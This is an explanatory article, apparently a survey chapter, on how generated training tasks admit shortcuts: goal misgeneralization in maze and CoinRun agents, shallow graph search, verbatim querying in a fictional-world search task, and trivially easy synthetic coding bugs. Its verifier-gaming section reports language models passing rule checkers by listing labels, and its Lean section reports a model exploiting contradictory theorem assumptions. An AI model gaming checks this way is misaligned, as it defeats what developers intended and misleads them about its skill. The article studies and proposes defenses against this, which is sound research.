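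A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Suppose the cheese is in the middle of the maze, away from the route to the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there does as well as possible on the proxy goal but earns no true reward. A mouse that goes to the corner first and then fetches the cheese does equally well on the proxy goal and loses only a little true return through the delay. The full name for such levels is "possibly" distinguishing because the definition requires only one proxy-optimal policy to do badly.

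A solvable non-distinguishing level is degenerate if the baseline is a policy that optimally pursues the proxy goal. But unsolvable levels are also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns zero when walls seal off the cheese, and is therefore optimal. About 18% of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable.

### Theorem 1

Suppose a fraction α of training levels is C-distinguishing, and that this fraction rises to β among the levels the agent meets after training. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

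By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on the new levels but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

The proof constructs such a policy, which does what one of the badly performing proxy-optimal policies would do on each distinguishing level and follows any proxy-optimal policy on all other levels. A single policy can combine these behaviours because the theorem assumes the agent can see which level it is in.

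On the non-distinguishing levels this policy loses nothing, because there whatever is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average loss in training is therefore

(1 − α) × 0 + α × (average loss on distinguishing levels) ≤ α ≤ ε,

which is small enough for training to accept. On the new levels, it loses more than C on a fraction β of them, so its average loss is greater than βC.

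For example, suppose that 1% of training levels and all new levels are distinguishing, and that a proxy-following policy loses more than half of the maximum return of 1 on each distinguishing level. Ignoring the true goal then lowers the average return by at most 0.01 in training but by more than 0.5 on the new levels. A developer who saw an average training return of 0.99 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

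The theorem applies to training that maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The usual method, *domain randomization*, does this by drawing levels from that distribution without selection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more favourable result for training that seeks out the levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

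To see what domain randomization does in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on 13×13 grids, with walls placed at random on a quarter of the squares. Each game had one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another whose levels were mostly distinguishing. The second generator supplied between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels in some runs, and none or all of them in others. They then tested the agents on levels from the second generator.

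"Cheese in the corner" follows the earlier maze experiment, and its proxy goal is the top left corner. In "cheese on a dish", the ordinary training levels put the cheese and a dish on the same square, and the distinguishing levels separate them. Touching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese gives a reward. "Keys and chests" has 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones.

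Agents pursued the proxy goal in "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests" until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In "cheese on a dish", about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they pursued the proxy goal competently, reaching the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use.

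Even at shares below 10%, the agents saw many counterexamples. Each round of training used 256 fresh levels for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps covered about 1.56 million levels. With a 1% share, the cheese-in-the-corner agent trained on roughly 15,600 levels from the distinguishing generator and still learned to head for the corner.

Longer training shows the agent more counterexamples without changing their share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in cheese on a dish, extending training from 200 million steps to as many as 1.5 billion. With a 0.1% share, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, additional training helped less and less. This agrees with the theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to optimal and so reduce ε. But it is an inefficient remedy, since at a share of 0.01% even 1.5 billion steps would include only about 1,200 distinguishing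 levels.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that larger shares helped more. The smallest nonzero share they tested was 2%, so a smaller one may be enough.

Language models that learn when to use tools may have a comparable threshold. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents learned to choose tools from superficial cues in the prompt, but that these shortcuts largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. The 1% to 10% from the games is a share of distinguishing levels, not a correlation, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

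### Does the theorem predict what agents learn?

The main objection to Theorem 1 is that it shows only that misgeneralization is possible. The policies that training might accept include at least one that follows the proxy goal, but also the one the developer wanted and many others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they do not model the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

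The objection is strong, because the proof applies equally well to absurd proxy goals. One such goal is "collect the coin if it is in the right half of the level, and otherwise stand still". On ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent with this goal would behave exactly as intended. Nobody expects an agent to learn this goal, although the theorem permits it.

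Results from CoinRun also suggest that agents can learn the intended goal even where the theorem does not rule out the proxy. The agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues collected the moved coin 59% of the time, mostly by accident. Ignoring the coin therefore loses at most 41% of the possible reward on levels where it has moved, or about 0.8% on average if those make up 2% of training levels. In the original CoinRun experiments, similar agents still failed nearly 2% of levels after training on an unlimited supply of them. If the agents in the 2% experiment were about as far from perfect, the theorem did not rule out ignoring the coin, yet they mostly learned to collect it. This is only a rough comparison between different training runs, but the result isn't surprising, because training keeps adjusting the network in response to individual rewards, including those from rare levels, rather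 than stopping at any policy that meets a threshold.

The experiments provide evidence, which the theorem does not, that ordinary training often teaches agents simple proxy goals. They also show how much the result depends on details that are not in the theorem. In cheese on a dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, to make the dish more prominent and the failure clearer. When they used one grid for each, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding more copies of the dish grid made the agents much more likely to pursue the dish, even though the levels and rewards, and therefore α, stayed the same and only the agent's view of the maze changed.

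The 1% threshold for this game therefore depends on how many times its designers copied the dish. The 10% thresholds came without duplication, so they are better evidence that agents prefer certain proxy goals on their own.

Even the random seed can affect what an agent learns. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring colour to shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made the lines vanish about half the time and the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights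 and the training levels.

Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The researchers traced much of this split to the way computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, an agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line. Agents do equally well in training whichever of the two channels they use.

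Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only five or ten agents would probably miss an outcome this rare.

A developer can remove some of this ambiguity by putting a second object in the training mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes mazes where an unrewarded distractor can appear alongside the goal. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, an agent that heads for anything red will waste steps, each of which reduces its reward by 0.1. Such a level distinguishes "go to the cross" from "go to something red", but not from "go to the red cross".

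Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxy goals that rely on simpler features than the true goal or that agents achieve more often. Collecting keys fits this description, because an agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest. But they did not test the prediction across a range of proxies, and no one can yet reliably calculate from a generator's settings which goal an agent will learn.

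### Memorizing individual levels

An agent can also succeed without the target skill by recognizing the level it is in and repeating a route that works there. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small maze where the agent sees only the squares next to it. In every level, blue tiles lead to the goal. But the agent can recognize one training level from its first view, and that level has a quicker route that doesn't follow the tiles. An agent that memorizes this route earns more reward on that level than one that follows the tiles. In a new level with the same first view but a different layout, it is likely to take the memorized route and fail.

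Garcin and colleagues measured how much information an agent's network carries about which level the agent is in. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 procedurally generated games in Procgen, then trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the network's internal activity. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

The classifier shows that the network contains this information, not that the agent uses it. But across the games and several ways of choosing training levels, the amount of information about the level correlated at 0.6 with the *generalization gap*, the difference between an agent's scores on its training levels and on the full range of levels. This is reasonable evidence that agents use the information, although games with more recognizable levels may also differ in other ways.

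Theory also links the gap to the number of training levels. Garcin and colleagues use an earlier result that limits it to

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / N),

where N is the number of training levels, D is the range within which the agent's expected returns lie, and I is the mutual information between the policy and the levels. Mutual information measures how much the agent's choices reveal about which level it is in. If all levels are equally common, it can be no larger than ln N, its value when the choices identify the level perfectly.

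Substituting ln N for I gives the worst case, in which the agent recognizes every training level. The gap can then be at most 23% of the range of returns with 200 levels, about 4% with 10,000, and about 1.5% with 100,000.

Cobbe and colleagues had earlier measured how the gap closes in CoinRun and in a random-maze game. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved after training on different numbers of levels.

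| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun the gap had almost vanished by 16,000 levels, while in the mazes it closed at about 128,000. Enough levels prevented memorization in both games, but the number needed depends on the game.

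Training on more levels helps because a memorized route works on only one of them. With more levels, an agent has to memorize more routes and gets less reward from each, while following the blue tiles works on every level. Running to the end of a CoinRun level also works on every level, as long as the generator keeps putting the coin there. An agent earns reward for that habit on each new level from the same generator, so adding levels cannot expose it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, about six times as many as had nearly closed the generalization gap in the original game, and the agents still ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

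## What do language models learn from degenerate reasoning and search tasks?

Language models learn shortcuts from generated text tasks, much as game agents do from generated levels. In one experiment, models learned to paste a whole question into a search engine instead of breaking it into steps, and they kept doing this on real questions, where it often failed. In another, a model asked for a general rule learned to list the labelled examples from the prompt instead. In both experiments, training on a version of the task that blocked the shortcut led to something closer to the intended skill.

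### Paths through random graphs

Finding a path through a graph is the text counterpart of solving a maze. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers, the type of network behind language models, a list of one-way links between numbered points, a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The links never formed a loop, and a path always existed. The same problem can be written in words, as rules such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", where finding a path means finding a proof. Networks trained on that version behaved similarly.

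Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to choose correctly. It is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. Suppose the start has two exits, one leading to the goal in five steps and the other to a dead end in two. The lookahead is two, because a solver that finds the dead end can take the other exit without first tracing it to the goal.

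In a graph with a lookahead of one, either the goal is next to the start or every wrong exit is an immediate dead end. A policy can solve all such graphs by stepping to the goal if it is adjacent and otherwise taking any exit that isn't a dead end. These graphs are degenerate if the target skill is searching several steps ahead.

An ordinary random generator produces mostly shallow graphs. In the "naïve" generator that Saparov and colleagues tested, each new point receives links from one to four earlier points, most often one, and the start and goal are random. With 41 points, the lookahead is typically one or two. Larger values are exponentially rarer, and those above six almost never occur.

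Making the graphs larger does little to make them deeper, as a simplified calculation shows. If every point after the first had exactly one incoming link, from a random earlier point, the 41st point would be on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40 ≈ 4.3 links from the first. Doubling the number of points would add only about 0.7 of a link. A random start and goal are usually closer together than the first and last points, extra links create shorter routes, and short wrong branches reduce the lookahead further.

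The "balanced" generator instead chooses the lookahead first. It lays a chain of that length from the start to the goal, then adds one or more wrong branches at least as long. Like a formula built around a planted solution, this graph would contain clues, because the start would be the only point with no incoming link and every other point would have exactly one. Saparov and colleagues therefore add a chain leading into the start, scatter extra points with varying numbers of links, and shuffle the numbering. They drew lookaheads evenly from 1 to 20. The maximum is 20 because two branches of 20 points plus the start use all 41 available points.

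They trained one six-layer network per generator, each on 883 million examples. The network trained on naïve graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including five, even though its training data contained some graphs that deep. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on both kinds of graph.

Training on long paths alone is not enough. A third network was trained on star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of equal length lead away from the start and one ends at the goal. It did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. In a star, every point except the start has exactly one incoming link, so a solver can trace the path back from the goal without choosing between links.

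Saparov and colleagues attribute the naïve network's failure to the scarcity of deep examples. It is unclear from the test scores whether the network had learned a specific shortcut or simply never learned to look far enough. Either way, nearly all of its training signal came from shallow graphs, on which a network could do well without searching deeply.

The balanced network did learn to search. Saparov and colleagues altered parts of its computation, observed the effects, and found that the network builds up, for each point, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer can merge two such sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. However, a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

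Even with a good generator, the task was hard to learn. As the graphs grew, fewer of the 14 networks trained at each size learned it. Larger networks did not reliably need less training, and writing out intermediate steps helped, but large graphs remained difficult. These were tiny networks trained only on this task, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's large models can search. To test larger models, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) introduced a set of graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, designed partly to detect reliance on search heuristics.

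### Learning to search in a fictional world

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching articles about a fictional world. The world has 1,000 people in 100 family trees, with friendships between them. Each person has attributes such as a date of birth, an occupation and a hobby, and a program fills in a template to write an article about them. A grammar generates questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven such steps, or *hops*. A logic program works out the correct answers from the world's records. No person or language model takes part in this process, so extra questions take almost no effort to produce and their answers are reliable.

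The agent sees only the question. It writes a search query, receives the three best-matching articles, and can search again, for up to ten turns. The target skill is *decomposition*, which here means finding Alice's parent and then looking up that parent's friends. The reward depends only on how well the final answer overlaps with the correct one, not on whether the agent took those steps.

Kabra and colleagues dropped all counting questions ("how many…") before training because these are easy to reward-hack. In a world of small families, the answers are presumably often small numbers that an agent can guess.

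They also corrected a bias in answer position in PhantomWiki, the generator they built on. PhantomWiki started from one person, followed the relationships forward, and always used the end of the chain as the answer. People at the edge of the network, such as those with few friends, were therefore answers too often, and an agent could have improved its guesses by favouring them. The new procedure places a random person at a random position in the chain and extends the chain in both directions, so the answer can be anywhere in it. Kabra and colleagues don't report how much an agent could have gained from the original bias.

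In the main result, four small models improved on all six tests after each was trained on about 55,000 of the plain multi-hop questions. The tests shared no facts with the fictional world. Scores are out of 100 and measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, rose from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA, which has two-hop questions about Wikipedia, and from 12.6 to 27.4 on FRAMES, where questions need up to 15 hops.

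The models did equally well in a new world of the same size, so they had not simply memorized the training world. The two Qwen models also learned to increase their number of searches roughly in proportion to the number of hops in a question. Llama-3.2-3B did this only up to a point, and Phi-4-mini did not do it at all, so good transfer did not depend on it.

Kabra and colleagues also trained the models on the same number of real questions. This worked better for tests based on the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7, compared with 52.2 after training on fictional data. On three newer tests, the Qwen models scored higher overall after training on fictional data.

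Two of the newer tests ask parallel questions, one with real names and the other with invented ones. In one pair of training runs, Qwen2.5-3B scored as follows:

| Training questions | Test with real names | Test with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 37.6 | 25.1 |
| Fictional | 35.9 | 34.8 |

Training on real questions gave slightly better results when the names were real but much worse results when they were invented. Kabra and colleagues conclude that real questions let a model rely on memorized facts. If the target skill is searching, a question the model can answer from memory is degenerate, just as a question about a film clip is degenerate if the model can answer it without watching the clip. An invented world rules out this shortcut because the model cannot know anything about it beforehand.

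### How extra conditions made questions easier

To find out which kinds of complexity help, Kabra and colleagues generated three sets of training questions about the same articles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on each set:

- **Hops** contained only chains of relationships.
- **Hops+Comparisons** added questions that compare two chains, such as whether the friend of Alice's parent is older than Bob's sister.
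- **Hops+Constraints** added up to three conditions on people in the chain, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?"

In each of the two extended sets, half the questions were plain and half had the added complexity. Questions with at most one condition counted as plain.

Overall, plain hops transferred to real questions at least as well as either extension, even though the extensions give the agent more conditions to check. Comparisons helped mainly with real comparison questions, especially for Llama, which had been weak on them. Constraints transferred worse than plain hops.

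A condition in the question can give away the answer. Suppose a question asks which friend of Alice's parent was born on 12 May 1971. Without the date, the agent has to find Alice's article, then her parent's, then the friend's. With the date, it can paste the entire question into the search engine. The engine converts texts into lists of numbers and returns the articles whose lists are closest to the query's, so the friend's article, which contains the same date, has a good chance of appearing in the top three. The agent can then reach the answer without identifying Alice's parent.

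Rare attributes narrow the search the most. If birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, the chance that another of the 1,000 people shared a particular person's birth date would be only about 5%. A common hobby would narrow the search much less. A condition on someone in the middle of the chain could also let the agent skip the hops before that person.

These questions meet the working definition of degenerate. The baseline policy searches for the question exactly as written, reads the results and answers without decomposing the question. The answer is correct, so accepting it is not a verifier error. In CLEVR's degenerate questions, the reference to the sphere was unnecessary because the scene had only one cube, whereas here the generator adds a description that is enough to answer the question without the rest of it.

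The habit carried over to real questions. According to Kabra and colleagues, agents trained with constraints used the question verbatim as their first search the vast majority of the time. When that failed, they almost always reworded the same query. Real questions rarely contain the revealing details that this shortcut depends on.

One example is the question "What song did Paul McCartney write for the performer of Valotte?" *Valotte* is an album by Julian Lennon, and the answer is "Hey Jude", which McCartney wrote to comfort him when he was a child. The agent trained with constraints searched for the full question and then for five close variations of it. The results mentioned both "Hey Jude" and one of Lennon's own songs, "Too Late for Goodbyes", and the agent answered with the latter. It had identified the performer, since four of the five variations included Lennon's name, but it only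 inserted the name into the old query and never searched separately for what McCartney wrote for Lennon.

The agent trained on plain hops first searched for who performed *Valotte*. It then wrongly guessed that the question might be about "Too Late for Goodbyes" and searched for who performed that song. Both searches led to Julian Lennon. It next searched for what McCartney had written for him and found "Hey Jude". Splitting up the question let the agent recover from its mistake, because each search had a specific answer that it could use in the next.

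This is good evidence that agents can carry a shortcut from a generated world to real tasks, though it has some gaps. Kabra and colleagues chose the *Valotte* pair as an illustration and give no exact figure for how often agents searched verbatim. One of the two Llama runs with constraints also became unstable, so they used an earlier version of that model. The comparison set diluted the plain questions about as much, which helps rule out dilution alone as the cause of the damage. A more direct test would be to remove only the constraint questions that a single search can answer and train again.

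### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

In the constraint questions, the agent answered correctly even when it took a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

The tasks describe eastbound and westbound trains and the cars they pull. The model must write a short logical rule that separates the two groups by their features. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A suitable rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car."

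A correct rule can be written in many ways, so verifiers usually run the output as a program and check that it labels every train in the task correctly, rather than comparing it with a single reference answer. But a model can pass this check without giving any rule, by listing the labels: "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound".

*Isomorphic perturbation testing* detects such lists by running the same output on a renamed copy of the task:

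1. The model reads the original task and produces one output.
2. The ordinary verifier checks whether that output labels train0 and train1 correctly.
3. The test renames train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, and renames their cars as well. It keeps the colours and other features, so the logical problem is unchanged.
4. A second verifier runs the original output on the renamed trains.
5. If the output passes the first check but fails the second, the test counts it as a shortcut.

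The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it doesn't mention t1 or t2. The test needs only the model's output, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

Helff and colleagues tested 16 models or settings on 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows the number of shortcuts for some of them, and the percentage of hard tasks each solved by finding a rule that still worked after renaming.

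| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Shortcuts were far more common on difficult tasks, with 459 in the two harder tiers and 41 in the two easier ones. But GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the total, so the trend mostly reflects one small model. Nano would have scored about 77% on the hard tasks under the ordinary verifier alone, and would have appeared well ahead of GPT-5.

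More reasoning effort also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. It also solved more hard tasks properly, but among those it didn't, the share with a shortcut rose from zero to about 9% and then 42%. One plausible explanation is that at low effort the model submits a wrong rule without checking it, while at high effort it checks its rules and submits a list when they fail.

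GPT-5 mini listed the eastbound trains one by one. Other lists looked like general rules. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any of several particular cars, one from each eastbound train. This rule applies only to the trains in that task.

Models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning against automatic verifiers produced no shortcuts, though Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models. This kind of reinforcement learning does not always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, produced 13.

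Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, using the ordinary verifier to reward one copy and the verifier that renames the trains to reward the other. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training.

For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the other levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward is 10. For the copy trained with renamed trains, the gap stayed close to zero. The verifier was the only difference between the runs, so this is direct evidence that rewarding lists teaches a model to write them.

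The shortcut exists only because the task gives each train a name and the verifier reuses those names. The same trains can test whether a model finds rules if the verifier also tries the output on trains with other names. Checking labels can also be enough if outputs cannot refer to trains by name. These tasks are not degenerate under the working definition, because a list is not a correct response to a request for a rule. Verifier fuzzing, which feeds a verifier outputs that should fail, could have exposed the problem before training.

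A model can avoid finding a general rule in ways that renaming doesn't detect. It could describe each eastbound train in full by its features, for example "three cars, the first red and short, the second blue and long", and join the descriptions with "or". As long as no westbound train matched a description, this output would pass both checks, because renaming leaves the features unchanged. Testing the output on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would detect this shortcut.

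Helff and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from one kind of task, logical rules about trains, and that the training experiment used only one fairly small model. It is still unknown how often models find similar shortcuts in other areas, such as mathematical or causal reasoning.

### Theorems with contradictory assumptions

Even a perfect verifier cannot help if translating a task has changed it. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. Its checker rarely accepts an invalid proof, which makes it an attractive source of rewards. But training a model to prove theorems takes many formal statements, and people have written relatively few, so developers use language models to translate ordinary maths problems into Lean.

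A faulty translation can introduce assumptions that contradict each other. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the resulting statement is *vacuously* true, whatever it concludes. A prover can then earn full credit by deriving the contradiction, without working on the intended problem.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that its model generated. The example assumes that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and that the tangent of an angle θ is 2√3. It concludes that θ = 5π/3. This is wrong, since the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3. But a prover can still derive it, because applying z² = −1 to z = 1 gives 1 = −1, from which any conclusion follows.

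This instance is ill-posed because the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. It is also degenerate if the target skill is solving that problem and the baseline policy just looks for contradictions. The checker works correctly, since the proof is valid for the statement it received.

To filter out such statements, Xin and colleagues replaced the conclusion with "False" and used their own prover to try to prove it from the same assumptions. A successful proof showed that the assumptions were contradictory, so they discarded the statement. Starting from 869,659 problems, they used this check and a model's quality ratings to select 712,073 statements.

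A proof of "False" shows that a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, but a failed attempt doesn't show that they are consistent, because the prover may have been too weak to find a contradiction. A stronger prover that later trains on the remaining statements might find one, so developers have a reason to repeat the check whenever their prover improves.

Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of the statements were incorrect even after filtering. Many could not be proved, and trying to prove them wasted computation. So the researchers searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, stopping when either search succeeded. This quickly rules out false statements but does not identify vacuous ones. If the assumptions are contradictory, both the statement and its negation have proofs, and whichever proof the prover finds first goes into the training data.

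Models do exploit these statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N places and has no shorter period. The translation required that no number below N be a period, including zero, but every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and a model submitted a proof that only derived the contradiction. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement, which only needed to exclude zero.

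Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a checker that uses Lean's standard automated methods to search for contradictory assumptions. These methods take little compute and give definite results, but they find only fairly simple contradictions.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test a proof after a model has written it. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because it relied on a contradiction in the theorem's assumptions. Unlike the DeepSeek check, this test requires no new proof, but it can miss a contradiction that the proof didn't use.

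Mei and Douglas's main example concerns the points where the Fresnel integral equals zero. The source lists the zeros in one region by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed that their horizontal coordinates kept increasing. That is impossible because the region contains zeros with horizontal coordinates arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Every language-model judge they tested accepted the translation, and only the placeholder check flagged it. They had designed that check because a review of this proof had exposed the error, so the example shows what the check can do but doesn't test it independently.

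It also shows that a vacuous theorem isn't always easy to prove. To find this contradiction, a prover must know where the zeros lie and use a symmetry of the function. This takes some real mathematics, but not the estimate of the zeros' positions that the theorem was meant to require.

Other translations have consistent assumptions but an empty conclusion. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems, lists several patterns of this kind, all of which Lean accepts. A translation may replace the whole conclusion with "True", or state only that some object exists without specifying any of its properties. It may also define the problem's central concept as "True", so that every theorem about that concept looks substantial but is trivial.

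Checks for contradictions miss such statements because the assumptions are consistent. Mei and Douglas therefore also test whether one of Lean's simplest proof methods can finish the proof. This test raises false alarms because some genuine theorems are that easy to prove. Across three existing datasets, their checks for vacuous statements raised 39 flags, 21 of them false alarms.

None of this work compares a prover trained on vacuous theorems with one trained without them, so it shows that models use the shortcut but not how far training strengthens it. The harm should differ from that of verbatim searching, which can lead an agent to a wrong answer. A prover that learned to look for contradictions would waste attempts on sound theorems, which contain none, and might fail to prove them, but Lean would reject any false proof.

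## How do synthetic coding and tool-use tasks become trivially solvable?

Generated coding tasks usually have to meet two conditions: the starting code fails at least one test, and a known solution passes them all. A task can meet both and still require almost no skill. The bug may be obvious, a file may reveal the fix, the tests may check too little, or the instructions may list every step. Recent pipelines discard many of the tasks they generate, but their counts of discarded tasks often combine trivial tasks with broken ones.

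### Breaking a working program

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) describes a widely used method for generating coding tasks. The researchers started with 128 repositories, or software projects stored with their history. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person checked the result. The researchers saved the working installation as a container, a sealed copy that starts in the same state every time. A program or a language model then damaged the code. If at least one previously passing test now failed, the damaged version became a task, and a language model wrote a bug report for it, styled as a user's complaint. Undoing the damage solves the task, so no one had to write a reference solution.

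Of 100,074 damaged versions, 50,137 broke a test. The whole collection cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) applies the same acceptance rule to projects in several programming languages, and acknowledges the rule's main weakness, which is that it confirms a bug exists but doesn't measure how much work the bug takes to find. For example, flipping a single comparison can break a test and so produce a valid task, but an agent learns little from flipping it back.

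### Bugs that are obvious on sight

Yang, Lieret and colleagues introduced bugs into code in several ways. A language model either inserted a deliberate bug into a function or rewrote the function from its description, in which case any bugs were accidental. A program made edits by fixed rules, such as deleting a loop or changing an operator. A model also reversed old changes to the project, and a program combined bugs that had already made tests fail.

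The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 bugs from each of the first four methods. They also trained a model to estimate how long an engineer would need to fix each bug, and its estimates matched human labels about 75% of the time. In the table, "easy" means under 15 minutes.

| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Rated easy | Solved by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inserts a deliberate bug | 56% | 44% | 80% or 61% |
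| Program applies a rule | 40% | 37% | 75% |
| Model reverses an old change | 34% | 21% | 56% |
| Model rewrites the function | 35% | 7% | 51% |
| Program combines bugs | 97% | 5% | not compared |

The paper gives two different counts for deliberate bugs, 802 and 605, so their place in the ranking is uncertain. But these bugs were the most likely to be rated "easy", even though the prompt asked for subtle bugs and suggested several kinds. Most of those the researchers spot-checked were simple assignment mistakes, such as storing two values under each other's names. An agent can notice such a mistake without understanding the rest of the project.

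Rule-based bugs can be just as obvious. One rule, which produced 2,661 of the tasks, deletes a line that assigns a value to a variable. If the function uses that variable later, Python raises an error that gives the variable's name and the line number, so running one failing test is enough to locate the bug.

*SWE-Hub* attributes this to where the edits are made. A change inside one function tends to cause a failure nearby, while in real software a fault in one module often causes symptoms in another. Its "Bug Agent" therefore makes changes that look like routine code cleanup but break something another component relies on, such as the order of results. Acceptance still only requires that a test fails, so it doesn't confirm that the cause and the symptom are far apart.

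In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) instead collected bugs that an agent introduced by accident. They told the agent to add a feature to a project without breaking anything, and kept the result as a bug whenever an existing test failed. For comparison, they told the same agent to introduce bugs on purpose. They also tested models on SWE-smith's bugs and on R2E-Gym, whose bugs come from reversing real changes by human programmers.

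| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Agent told to add bugs | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| Agent told to add features | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

The accidental bugs were hardest for two of the three models. GPT-4o did worse on the deliberate ones, although the paper describes the accidental bugs as hardest for all three.

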